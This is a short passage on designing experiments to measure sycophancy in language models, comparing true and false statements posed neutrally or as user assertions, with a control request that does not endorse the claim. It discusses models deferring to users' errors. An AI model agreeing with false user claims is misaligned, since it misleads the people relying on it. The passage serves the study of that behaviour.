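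To compare a model's leaning on the test with sycophancy, researchers need to present the same true and false statements both as neutral questions and as a user's assertions. The true statements show whether a user's opinion makes the model agree with everything or only with errors. Researchers also need a version that makes the same request for help without endorsing the statement, because a model that answers the request and ignores the claim could otherwise look as if it were deferring to the user.
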